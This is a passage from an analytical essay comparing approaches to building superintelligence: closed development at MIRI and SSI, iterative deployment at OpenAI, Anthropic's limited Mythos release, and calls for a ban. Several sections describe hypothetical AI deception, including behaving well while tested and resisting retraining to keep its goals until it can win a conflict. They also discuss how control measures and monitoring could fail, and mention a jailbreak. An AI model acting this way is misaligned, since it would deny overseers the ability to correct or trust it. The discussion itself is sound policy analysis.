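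The institute never built a friendly AI. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concentrated on the theory of alignment. MIRI (2017) announced it was starting to explore new lines of research, and a year later it decided to keep most of its results private.

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI no longer planned to build the system itself, but hoped to understand alignment well enough to pass the knowledge on to whoever did. Soares described this as "taking a straight shot at the core research problems". Six years later, SSI used the phrase "straight shot" to describe itself.

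MIRI adopted the policy partly because nobody could predict which safety ideas would also make AI more capable. Soares compared two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer but doesn't speed them up. Probability theory cannot classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI should share alignment research as widely as possible if it turned out like interval arithmetic, but publishing it might help people build dangerous systems sooner if it turned out like probability theory. Researchers might need years to find out which it was.

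Soares also thought that secrecy would help people think. He and MIRI's other researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. When the institute held closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, they reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy they could have the idea first, discuss it with colleagues, and worry about publication later. They would also save the time it takes to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. Soares argued that the physicist Michael Faraday's notebooks were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned the insights into a few equations.

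He said he expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, get less criticism from scientists elsewhere, and help outside researchers less. If it waited too long to publish, others would have less time to build on its findings, or might waste effort rediscovering them.

At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the new research had largely failed. This is only weak evidence against SSI, because MIRI was a small non-profit that worked mostly on theory and was looking for an alternative to the methods behind modern AI. But outsiders had little chance to find the mistakes earlier or learn from them afterwards. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares now want would cover private projects too.

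### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

SSI returned to the older ambition of building the system itself. Quartz reported that on the day of the launch Sutskever promised "revolutionary breakthroughs produced by a small cracked team" ("cracked" is slang for extremely skilled). According to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*, he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety rather than "trust and safety", the usual name for content moderation on websites.

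Safe Superintelligence (SSI) says in the founding statement on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that it treats safety and capability as technical problems to solve "in tandem". SSI plans to increase capability as fast as possible while ensuring that its safety "always remains ahead", so that it can "scale in peace". It has no product cycles to distract its staff, and it expects its business model to protect safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

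SSI wants to avoid commercial pressure to rush, but it still intends to move as fast as safety allows. That makes it extremely important that safety stays ahead of capability. SSI's statement doesn't explain how the company measures this, or what it would do if capability overtook safety. Outsiders will find this promise much harder to check than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is open to plenty of criticism but at least sets capability thresholds.

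Patel asked Sutskever how SSI differed from other companies that hoped to make superintelligence go well. Sutskever replied that it had a different technical approach, based on ideas about generalisation that he wanted to investigate. He would not describe the most important ones, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He also wanted companies to aim for an AI that cared about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to build than one that cared only about people, since the AI would itself be sentient. He would have liked some cap on the power of the strongest systems too, but was not sure how to impose one.

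### Sutskever's change of view

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of the market, which he called a "rat race" that forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change its plan because the work might take a long time and because he thought it valuable for the most powerful AI to be out in the world.

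He had changed his mind about the second of these over the previous year, and now placed more importance on releasing AI in steps and in advance. He said that people find it very hard to imagine systems that do not exist yet, much as the young find it hard to imagine being old and frail, and that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine such systems. In his view, an essay about a powerful AI is interesting, but watching one at work is a different experience. He predicted that as AI becomes visibly more powerful, governments and the public will want to act, fierce competitors will start to cooperate on safety, and the companies will become "much more paranoid".

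Sutskever's reason for release is therefore mainly political. Patel suggested another reason, that engineers have made aeroplanes and the Linux operating system safer mostly by putting them into use and correcting the failures. Sutskever did not dispute this, but replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He thinks every plan includes gradual steps, and that companies differ only in what they release first.

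Someone could accept the political reason and still believe that a small team can solve the technical problem alone. A company might also be able to show its system to governments and selected scientists without selling it, although Sutskever spoke of a benefit from AI "being in the public". The political reason probably applies less to SSI now than it did in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that make the power of AI much easier to see, so the world no longer needs SSI to demonstrate it.

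Sutskever's description of the system he has in mind complicates the idea of making it safe before release. He imagines something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. Release would include a period of trial and error in which many copies learned different jobs. The public would therefore live with a system that had changed since the developer tested it. Assurance in advance would have to cover everything the system might learn later, not just its behaviour on the day of release.

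### Nvidia's investment and the August rumour

SSI's official plan did not change after the interview. On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a long-term partnership, and the announcement still describes SSI as a straight-shot laboratory with one product (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia made what both companies called a substantial investment in SSI, which will also get access to Nvidia's newest systems.

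SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). It added that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling". This is the most SSI has said about its progress, and only outsiders to whom SSI shows its work can check it. Nvidia said in its announcement that it invested after "rare access" to the research.

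The two companies did not disclose the sum. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of several billion dollars, and FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, puts it at $5 billion. An investment of $5 billion would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. The company has roughly 50 employees.

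That summer Gavin Baker, whose investment firm Atreides owns part of SSI, said on a podcast that the company would launch its first model in August. On 26 August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported his claim that the launch would come by early the following week. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, had just written that he had access to a new model that might be the most important release of the year, but he did not name the model or its maker. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that scattered clues pointed to SSI. It also repeated an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

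A model with that ability would keep updating its weights as it read new material, whereas the weights of today's models stay fixed after training. The rumour fits Sutskever's description of an eager student, which may be why many people found it believable. But SSI confirmed none of this, and Sutskever did not comment.

SSI had released no model by 25 November, according to FutureSearch, and no product or research paper in more than two years. In a separate forecast, FutureSearch considers a release in 2027 much more plausible than one in the last weeks of 2026, because SSI first has to train and align a large model on its new computers. Baker may have been wrong about the plan, or SSI may have changed it. A private model may well exist, and a few investors may have used it, but nobody has shown this publicly.

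### Pressure from investors

SSI planned to escape commercial pressure, but critics can reasonably object that its investors will bring the pressure back. Sutskever saw this happen at OpenAI, which he helped found as a non-profit. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI needed so much computing power that it effectively became a commercial enterprise "to pay the bills", in Sam Altman's words. It capped its investors' returns and left a non-profit board in control, but still ended up in the race that SSI wants to avoid.

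Soares noted in 2018 that many start-up founders found it easier to focus when they worked in secret and took no outside venture capital. SSI works in secret, but its backers include the venture capital firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, as well as Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google builds rival models. Nvidia sells chips to SSI's competitors and will draw on SSI's insights to develop its future products. Globes reported an estimate that some investors were already pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

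The best reply is that investors and customers create different kinds of pressure. A company that sells models loses money every week that it delays a release. SSI has no sales, so its investors don't lose any when it delays. Their reward depends on the final system, and a disastrous early release could destroy that reward. In 2024 The Information mocked SSI's proposal to investors for its "total absence of any business plan", but people who invested on those terms have little reason to complain about the lack of a product.

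SSI's conduct so far supports this reply. It refused an offer from Meta while raising money at a valuation of $32 billion, although Daniel Gross, a co-founder and its chief executive at the time, left for Meta. It also released nothing in August 2026, and FutureSearch concludes that outside pressure has not yet forced it to act. The lack of a release is weaker evidence than it may seem, since SSI may have had nothing ready.

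The reply holds only while the money lasts. In the interview, Patel mentioned public estimates that companies like OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, $8 billion would last about a year and a half. SSI surely spends much less, and Sutskever argues that its research is less fragmented and that it does not need computers to serve customers. But it is about to use ten times as much computing power, and he expects an AI that learns as well as a person to take between 5 and 20 years. Asked how SSI would make money, he said the answer "will reveal itself". Unless SSI finds a source of income soon, it will probably have to return to investors several times before it has a superintelligence, and each time they could ask for a product first.

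## The case for releasing each step and learning from use

Sutskever's change of view brought him closer to the policy of OpenAI, the company he had left. OpenAI releases increasingly capable models one at a time, so that its staff and everyone else can learn from using each one before the next arrives. It calls this iterative deployment and has defended it since 2023 as the most careful way to bring AGI into the world.

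### OpenAI's argument

In 2019 OpenAI held back the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was nervous about their effect on society. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls this "a misplaced worry" but says it led OpenAI to the policy of iterative deployment, which he counts among the most important things the company has figured out.

The first full statement of the policy is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023. OpenAI wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right", as could happen if a very powerful system arrived before anyone had experience with a weaker one. It planned to release less powerful versions first and make its mistakes while the stakes were low. Like Sutskever, OpenAI thought safety and capability were hard to separate, and it said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable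 models. But it concluded that people should use those models, rather than that a small team should work on them in private.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, says the case for releasing each step depends on whether AI progress is sudden or continuous. If AI leaps suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, today's systems are useful mainly as practice for that moment, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to deserve, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If AI improves continuously, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now believes that progress is continuous, and therefore that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

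Supporters of releasing each step expect three benefits. Real use exposes faults that tests miss. Governments, companies and the public adapt more easily to several small changes than to one enormous one, and can write rules for systems they have actually used. Wide access also stops power from gathering in a few companies. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies developed traffic laws, driving licences, seatbelts and crash tests. By that analogy, a company that released nothing until it had a superintelligence would be releasing it into a society without comparable safeguards.

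Even if a closed laboratory succeeded, a superintelligence that did exactly what its owner wanted would give that owner enormous power, and making it more reliable would increase that power. Releasing each step only partly solves this problem, because customers can use the model only on the company's terms, and the company can withdraw it or keep a better one for itself.

### Faults that appeared only in use

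In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe several systems that passed their developers' tests and then failed. One, made by the hospital software company Epic, was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

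The tool's predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Old records contained this information, so the tool could "predict" cases that a doctor had already spotted. In a hospital, the warning was useful only if it came before the prescription. Epic could have repeated its tests on the same records for years without noticing the problem, although a sceptical reviewer might have found it by asking when each piece of information became available.

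Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Testers in a closed laboratory could easily have held a long conversation with it if they had thought to, but with millions of users, someone was bound to try one.

Releasing a model can teach a company how people will react, which it cannot learn by studying the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a hidden restriction to stop customers from using it to train other AI models. According to Pearl's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* (2026), researchers reacted with unusual anger. Within two days of the release, Anthropic had apologised and promised to change the restriction.

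These cases support learning from use, but not all such learning requires a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. When a limited number of employees used it, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and let some employees use the model again. The company presents this as evidence for iterative deployment, but a laboratory that never released anything could have learned the same lesson. Outside users mainly add variety, since they bring tasks, data and bad intentions that the company's staff may not have.

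### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most thorough case for learning from use, although, unlike OpenAI and SSI, they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

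They forecast that AI will change society over decades, however fast the models improve. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity hardly affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Where errors can do serious harm, even the products take a long time to develop. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but because a car that is still learning can kill someone, the process took more than two decades.

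On this view, most of the benefits and risks of AI come from its deployment, not its development. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a criminal from a marketing department. Refusing all such requests would make it useless to honest customers, while accepting them would help criminals. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making "a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

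They would therefore put the main defences outside the model. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people from phishing no matter who or what wrote the message. If they are right, a closed laboratory cannot determine whether its system is safe by studying the system alone, because safety depends partly on the defences of hospitals, banks and power companies that have had no access to it.

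Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its environment. People who fear superintelligence usually expect a sufficiently capable system to gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising, but think that people can prevent it from turning into power. They would borrow methods from other kinds of engineering:

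- Least privilege means giving a system only the access it needs for its task.
- Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit.
- Reversible actions let people undo what a system has done.
- Audits and monitoring let people step in without approving every decision.

They expect companies to adopt such controls mostly out of self-interest, since a poorly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be good business.

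Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the worry that an AI might hide bad goals by arguing that organisations don't hand over important decisions until a system has proved reliable at less important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some quickly, it would be withdrawn for repair long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This argument is convincing for a clumsy system, but much less so for one that behaves well because it knows it is being tested, since that system would have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on outside defences that don't require the model to be honest.

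Their optimism about control also depends on a forecast that AI alone will not be much more capable than people who use AI. They accept that chess is an exception, because a human partner can hardly improve on the machine's moves, but they expect few important tasks to be like this. If scientific research or political persuasion turns out to resemble chess, supervising the systems that do it will be much harder.

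They favour policies that build resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, over nonproliferation, which restricts powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such systems is already widespread. Under nonproliferation, they say, the world would depend on a few models and share their weaknesses, and only researchers at a few companies could study the best systems closely. They concede that some measures they recommend, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

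### How they responded to 2026

The hacking abilities of the new models were a difficult test for this view, because a criminal can use a new model at once, without the reorganisation a factory would need. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They say their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more and on how defenders respond, and that it never depended on slow adoption.

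Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent. These programs test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs to find the ones that break it. Fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited most, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to follow this pattern eventually, but not smoothly. They recall an earlier period of the internet when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites, and they worry about schools, hospitals and power grids that have few defences now.

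They estimate that restricting a model's release gains defenders a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They say that testing models before release could help defenders use that time to prepare, but they object to making restriction the main defence, because a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. He takes the possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress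 towards recursive self-improvement. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents had written about open-ended research questions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, in which resilience should be central.

### Limited release: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took a middle course with Claude Mythos Preview when it published a 244-page safety document on 7 April 2026 for a model it did not intend to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* explains that Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before less responsible developers had models equally good at hacking.

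Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. About 50 organisations received access at first, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Anthropic later added more, many of which maintain software that other organisations rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

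The partners soon found more flaws than anyone could fix. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that the team behind the Firefox browser fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs found with Mythos. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but the projects had repaired only 97, about 6%. Most of the flaws did not give an attacker a working method. Still, the project showed that there were too few people to check and repair software. A laboratory that kept Mythos to itself could have counted the flaws, but it would have learned much less about how slowly people repair them.

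Critics objected that one company was deciding whom to protect. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* points out that Anthropic has a finite staff and will miss things, and that if it misses a flaw in a hospital's software, the people harmed will have had no say. It also says that Aisle, a security company, reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. If other models can do the same work, restricting Mythos keeps less from attackers than it seems to. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. Its title raises another objection, that limited release gives the most powerful tools to organisations that are already powerful.

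Anthropic widened access on 9 June by releasing Fable 5 to the public. Three days later it shut off both Fable and Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, because the US government had placed export controls on them. According to Masnick and Gellis, who covered the dispute for Techdirt, the cause was a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. More than 80 security experts called the shutdown reckless because it took the tools away from defenders as well. Customers got Fable back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

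The episode supports gradual release in one respect, because Anthropic had kept the weights and could withdraw the models within hours or days. But the safeguards that Anthropic had thought good enough for the public did not satisfy the government for even a week. Limited release also did little to protect its users' access, since the vetted defenders lost it along with everyone else.

### When learning from mistakes fails

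Learning from mistakes works only if people survive them. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot embarrassed the company, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence would probably do more harm, and some researchers think it could kill everyone. People must also be able to recognize the mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor write that investigators can fairly easily trace the harm from a transport accident to a faulty product, whereas researchers still dispute what social media has done to its users. They expect some uses of AI to resemble social media. If so, people could use a harmful system for years without learning what was wrong with it.

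OpenAI does not propose to find out by trial and error whether a superintelligence is safe. In 2023 its leaders, who then included Sutskever, wrote that "we can't just be reactive" about a risk to humanity's existence. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, which rules out deploying a superintelligence that nobody can control, also suggests that the whole field might have to slow down as AI nears the ability to improve itself. The 2025 statement also allows for models so dangerous that OpenAI would test them only in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release the models' inventions but not the models. These precautions are sensible, but they make the last step look much like closed development. Iterative deployment may prepare people for a superintelligence, but the developer will still need some other way to decide whether to release it.

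Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, doubts that the company would be cautious enough. Fortune (2025) reports his complaint that the 2025 statement subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This would be a poor rule for a risk that may produce no such evidence until after release. In his 2026 principles, Altman promises to err on the side of caution and relax limits as evidence comes in. This is closer to what Brundage wants, but Altman doesn't say how much evidence is enough.

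Each release also shows rivals what is possible and brings in money for the next model. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that deployment might accelerate "an unsafe race" and said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki called the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape" and asked for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that learning by release also suits OpenAI's business. The company would therefore have a reason to make the argument whether or not it is right.

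Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulators have ended many races to cut corners by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. The example is encouraging, but it concerns accidents that officials can see because they happen on public roads. We can learn little from it about a race between laboratories to build stronger models. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about that race than about a race to deploy the models.

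Release policy does not directly affect the models a company keeps for itself. If, as Mills reported, OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far more powerful than any they have released, the public may be adapting to a step the companies have already passed. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in the spring that keeping models for internal use is itself risky, and urged Anthropic to release Mythos with strict safeguards. Earlier releases would narrow the gap between public and internal models, but can't close it while companies need time to test each model.

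Narayanan answers that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, because the rest of the world will still adopt AI slowly. But a developer can use its own model for AI research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Altman and Pachocki expect that within a few years the pace of progress will depend on how much AI contributes to that research. If they are right, a company could still release a model every few months, as it does now, but each could be so much more capable than the last that using one would teach people little about the next.

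## The case for not building it until it can be controlled

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it and however good their intentions. They think neither a closed laboratory nor a series of careful releases can make it safe. They want an indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing centres it needs and research into better algorithms.

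### From training to takeover

The argument starts with the fact that developers can reward an AI's behaviour but cannot write a goal into it, and many different goals produce the same behaviour. A page on the book's website gives the example of training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI may come to care about red barns, or it may come to like bright colours, smooth movements of its arm or approving looks from its owner. Each of these preferences gets the barn painted, so training cannot distinguish between them. They lead to different actions only when the AI has other options.

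Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened in human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more children, but people ended up with separate desires that tended to lead to children. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page on the site, gives the desire for hot meals as an example. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, they could satisfy many of their desires without reproducing. Few men now donate to sperm banks, although a donor could have hundreds of children.

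The next step in the argument is that a superintelligence with unintended goals would resist correction. Whatever its goals are, it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps running, keeps those goals and gains more resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. An AI with no hostility toward its developers might still stop them from retraining it if it worked out that the retrained version would no longer pursue its current goals. Its best plan may be to behave well until it is strong enough to win a conflict.

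Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win such a conflict because it would be far better than people at strategy, persuasion and invention. Developers would therefore need control methods that already work on the first system able to win.

### Only one try

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to launching space probes. NASA's engineers could not repair the Viking 1 lander by hand once it was on Mars, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive the corrections the engineers relied on to fix mistakes, and NASA never regained contact.

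NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that had leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during 11 months in zero gravity. No test on Earth could have reproduced those conditions exactly. NASA also understood the probe's physics far better than anyone understands what happens inside a language model.

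Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker AI, but objects that they would then have to apply the lessons to a system that differs in the most important respect, because it could defeat humans. In his words, "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence". Similarly, lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, since a clever thief would return the ten dollars to get the billion.

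On this view, keeping the system unreleased does not help, because the danger begins once a sufficiently capable system exists and can influence anything beyond its own computer, including the staff who read its answers. A company could isolate the system more thoroughly, but would then learn only how it behaves when it has no chance of taking control. Delaying release would give a laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence time to study weaker systems, but the laboratory still could not try again if it lost control of a superintelligent one.

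The company might use that time to have AI solve the alignment problem. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* replies that an AI able to solve it would also be capable of deception, and that people could not tell a sound solution from a flawed one or a trap. Even if the AI is honest, developers who keep rejecting plans until they find no flaw may end up with a plan too complicated for them to find its flaws.

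### Criticisms and replies

A review in Lawfare objects that the book's conclusion depends on three questions it does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that selective breeding is a better comparison for AI training than evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, whereas a breeder can notice an aggressive puppy and change which dogs to breed. Developers can likewise test a model, change its training and examine its internals. This makes a bad outcome less likely than the comparison with evolution implies. But breeders select for the behaviour they see, so they would have much more trouble with an animal clever enough to fake good behaviour.

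Christiano also expects developers to learn a lot from trial and error before any AI could win. Sam Marks, another researcher, adds that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond. Yudkowsky agrees that developers can learn something but questions whether they will learn enough. A reader commenting on *Irretrievability* responds that this is a disagreement about how much they will learn, and that Yudkowsky's post has no argument to settle it.

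The comment seems right, because Yudkowsky's examples show that careful engineers can fail at a first attempt, but not how often they do. Having only one try makes failure worse, but not necessarily more likely. He also cites the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop Germany in 1940, after which France got no second chance. But Germany's attack through the Ardennes forest was also a gamble on one attempt, and it succeeded.

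Whether there is only one try depends partly on how power is distributed. Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a single try to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Some people hope to avoid such a point by having several superintelligences that keep one another in check. Yudkowsky answers that the machines could negotiate with one another, and would gain more by dividing up the world than by protecting people. If the plan failed, there would still be no second attempt, but the same is true of Yudkowsky's proposed ban if one country secretly breaks it.

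Other critics think the theory is too hard to test. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among the main critiques of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares do give little weight to the good behaviour of today's chatbots, because it occurs in conditions similar to their training. But they cite bad behaviour, such as xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", as a sign that developers lack control.

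This asymmetry is partly justified, since a company that can't control a weak model probably can't control a strong one, while success with a weak model is less informative about a strong one. But if good behaviour never counts against the theory, no experiment on current models can refute it. Evidence on how well alignment training carries over to new situations should be able to count for or against the theory.

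### The 2025 Statement

Someone can oppose building a superintelligence without being sure that it would kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 and quoted in full by Hardin, takes this position. It calls for a prohibition on development that would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build such a system safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in".

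The Statement would prohibit development as well as release, so a company could not build a superintelligence in private and seek agreement afterwards. The prohibition would not expire after a set time, and a signatory writing in Asia Times contrasts it with the temporary pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. More than 1,000 experts and public figures signed initially, and the Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 signatures on launch day.

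The Future of Life Institute published polling with the Statement. Only 5% of respondents supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, so polls by other organizations with different wording would be a useful check. Still, these figures would have to be very wrong for there to be strong public support for building a superintelligence now.

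One objection is that the Statement sets no test for either condition. It doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or how small a chance of disaster they should call safe. "Public buy-in" could mean a vote in one country, a majority of the world's population or a favourable opinion poll. A short public statement can leave these details to legislators, who would have to settle them in any law.

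The condition about scientific consensus would require scientists to agree that a superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one, so their evidence would have to come from theory and weaker systems. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument will find experiments on weaker systems inadequate. By their reasoning, the condition may amount to a permanent ban unless the theory improves enormously.

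### A system with no goals of its own

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, also warns about unintended goals. It concludes that developers should stop building ever more capable agents, which are systems that pursue goals by taking actions, and instead build Scientist AI, a system that only explains and predicts. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it.

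Scientist AI would have two parts. One would propose theories that might explain the available data and estimate how probable each is. The other would use all these theories to answer questions, giving its answers as probabilities. Today's chatbots learn to imitate what people write and then to give answers people like. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its data as something somebody wrote, perhaps because it is true and perhaps for another reason.

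One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Suppose an agent wants to change a power company's software. Scientist AI assigns 70% probability to a theory on which the change has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and 30% to a theory on which the chance is 10%. The overall chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 3%. If the company allows no more than 1%, the guardrail blocks the change, even though the risk is below that limit under the more likely theory. Scientist AI could also help people do research, including on whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent.

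It is doubtful that such a system would stay free of goals. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise Elon Musk's plan for a "truth-seeking" AI partly because a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would have little use for healthy, free people. Bengio's system is not meant to care about truth in this sense, but many different motives could lead an AI to make accurate predictions. If it came to want accuracy, for example, it might choose answers that made the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues propose training it to answer as if its answers had no effect on the world, which would address this danger if the training worked as intended.

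Even a system with no goals can become part of an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to make money, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could do this automatically.

Competition is another difficulty, because companies earn money from agents that finish whole tasks. The guardrail would let them keep selling agents, which makes the proposal more realistic. But the guardrail would have to predict the effects of plans made by agents that may be more capable than it is, and companies would have to accept the delay and expense of checking those plans.

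### Counting the deaths from delay

If a superintelligence could save lives, delaying it would also do harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) tries to measure that harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a superintelligence that goes well to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart disease who is deciding whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation. His calculations count only the length and quality of life of people alive now.

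In his simplest model, people must either launch a superintelligence immediately or never do so. Without one, they live another 40 years on average, and with a successful one, another 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.971.

The break-even risk is therefore about 97%.

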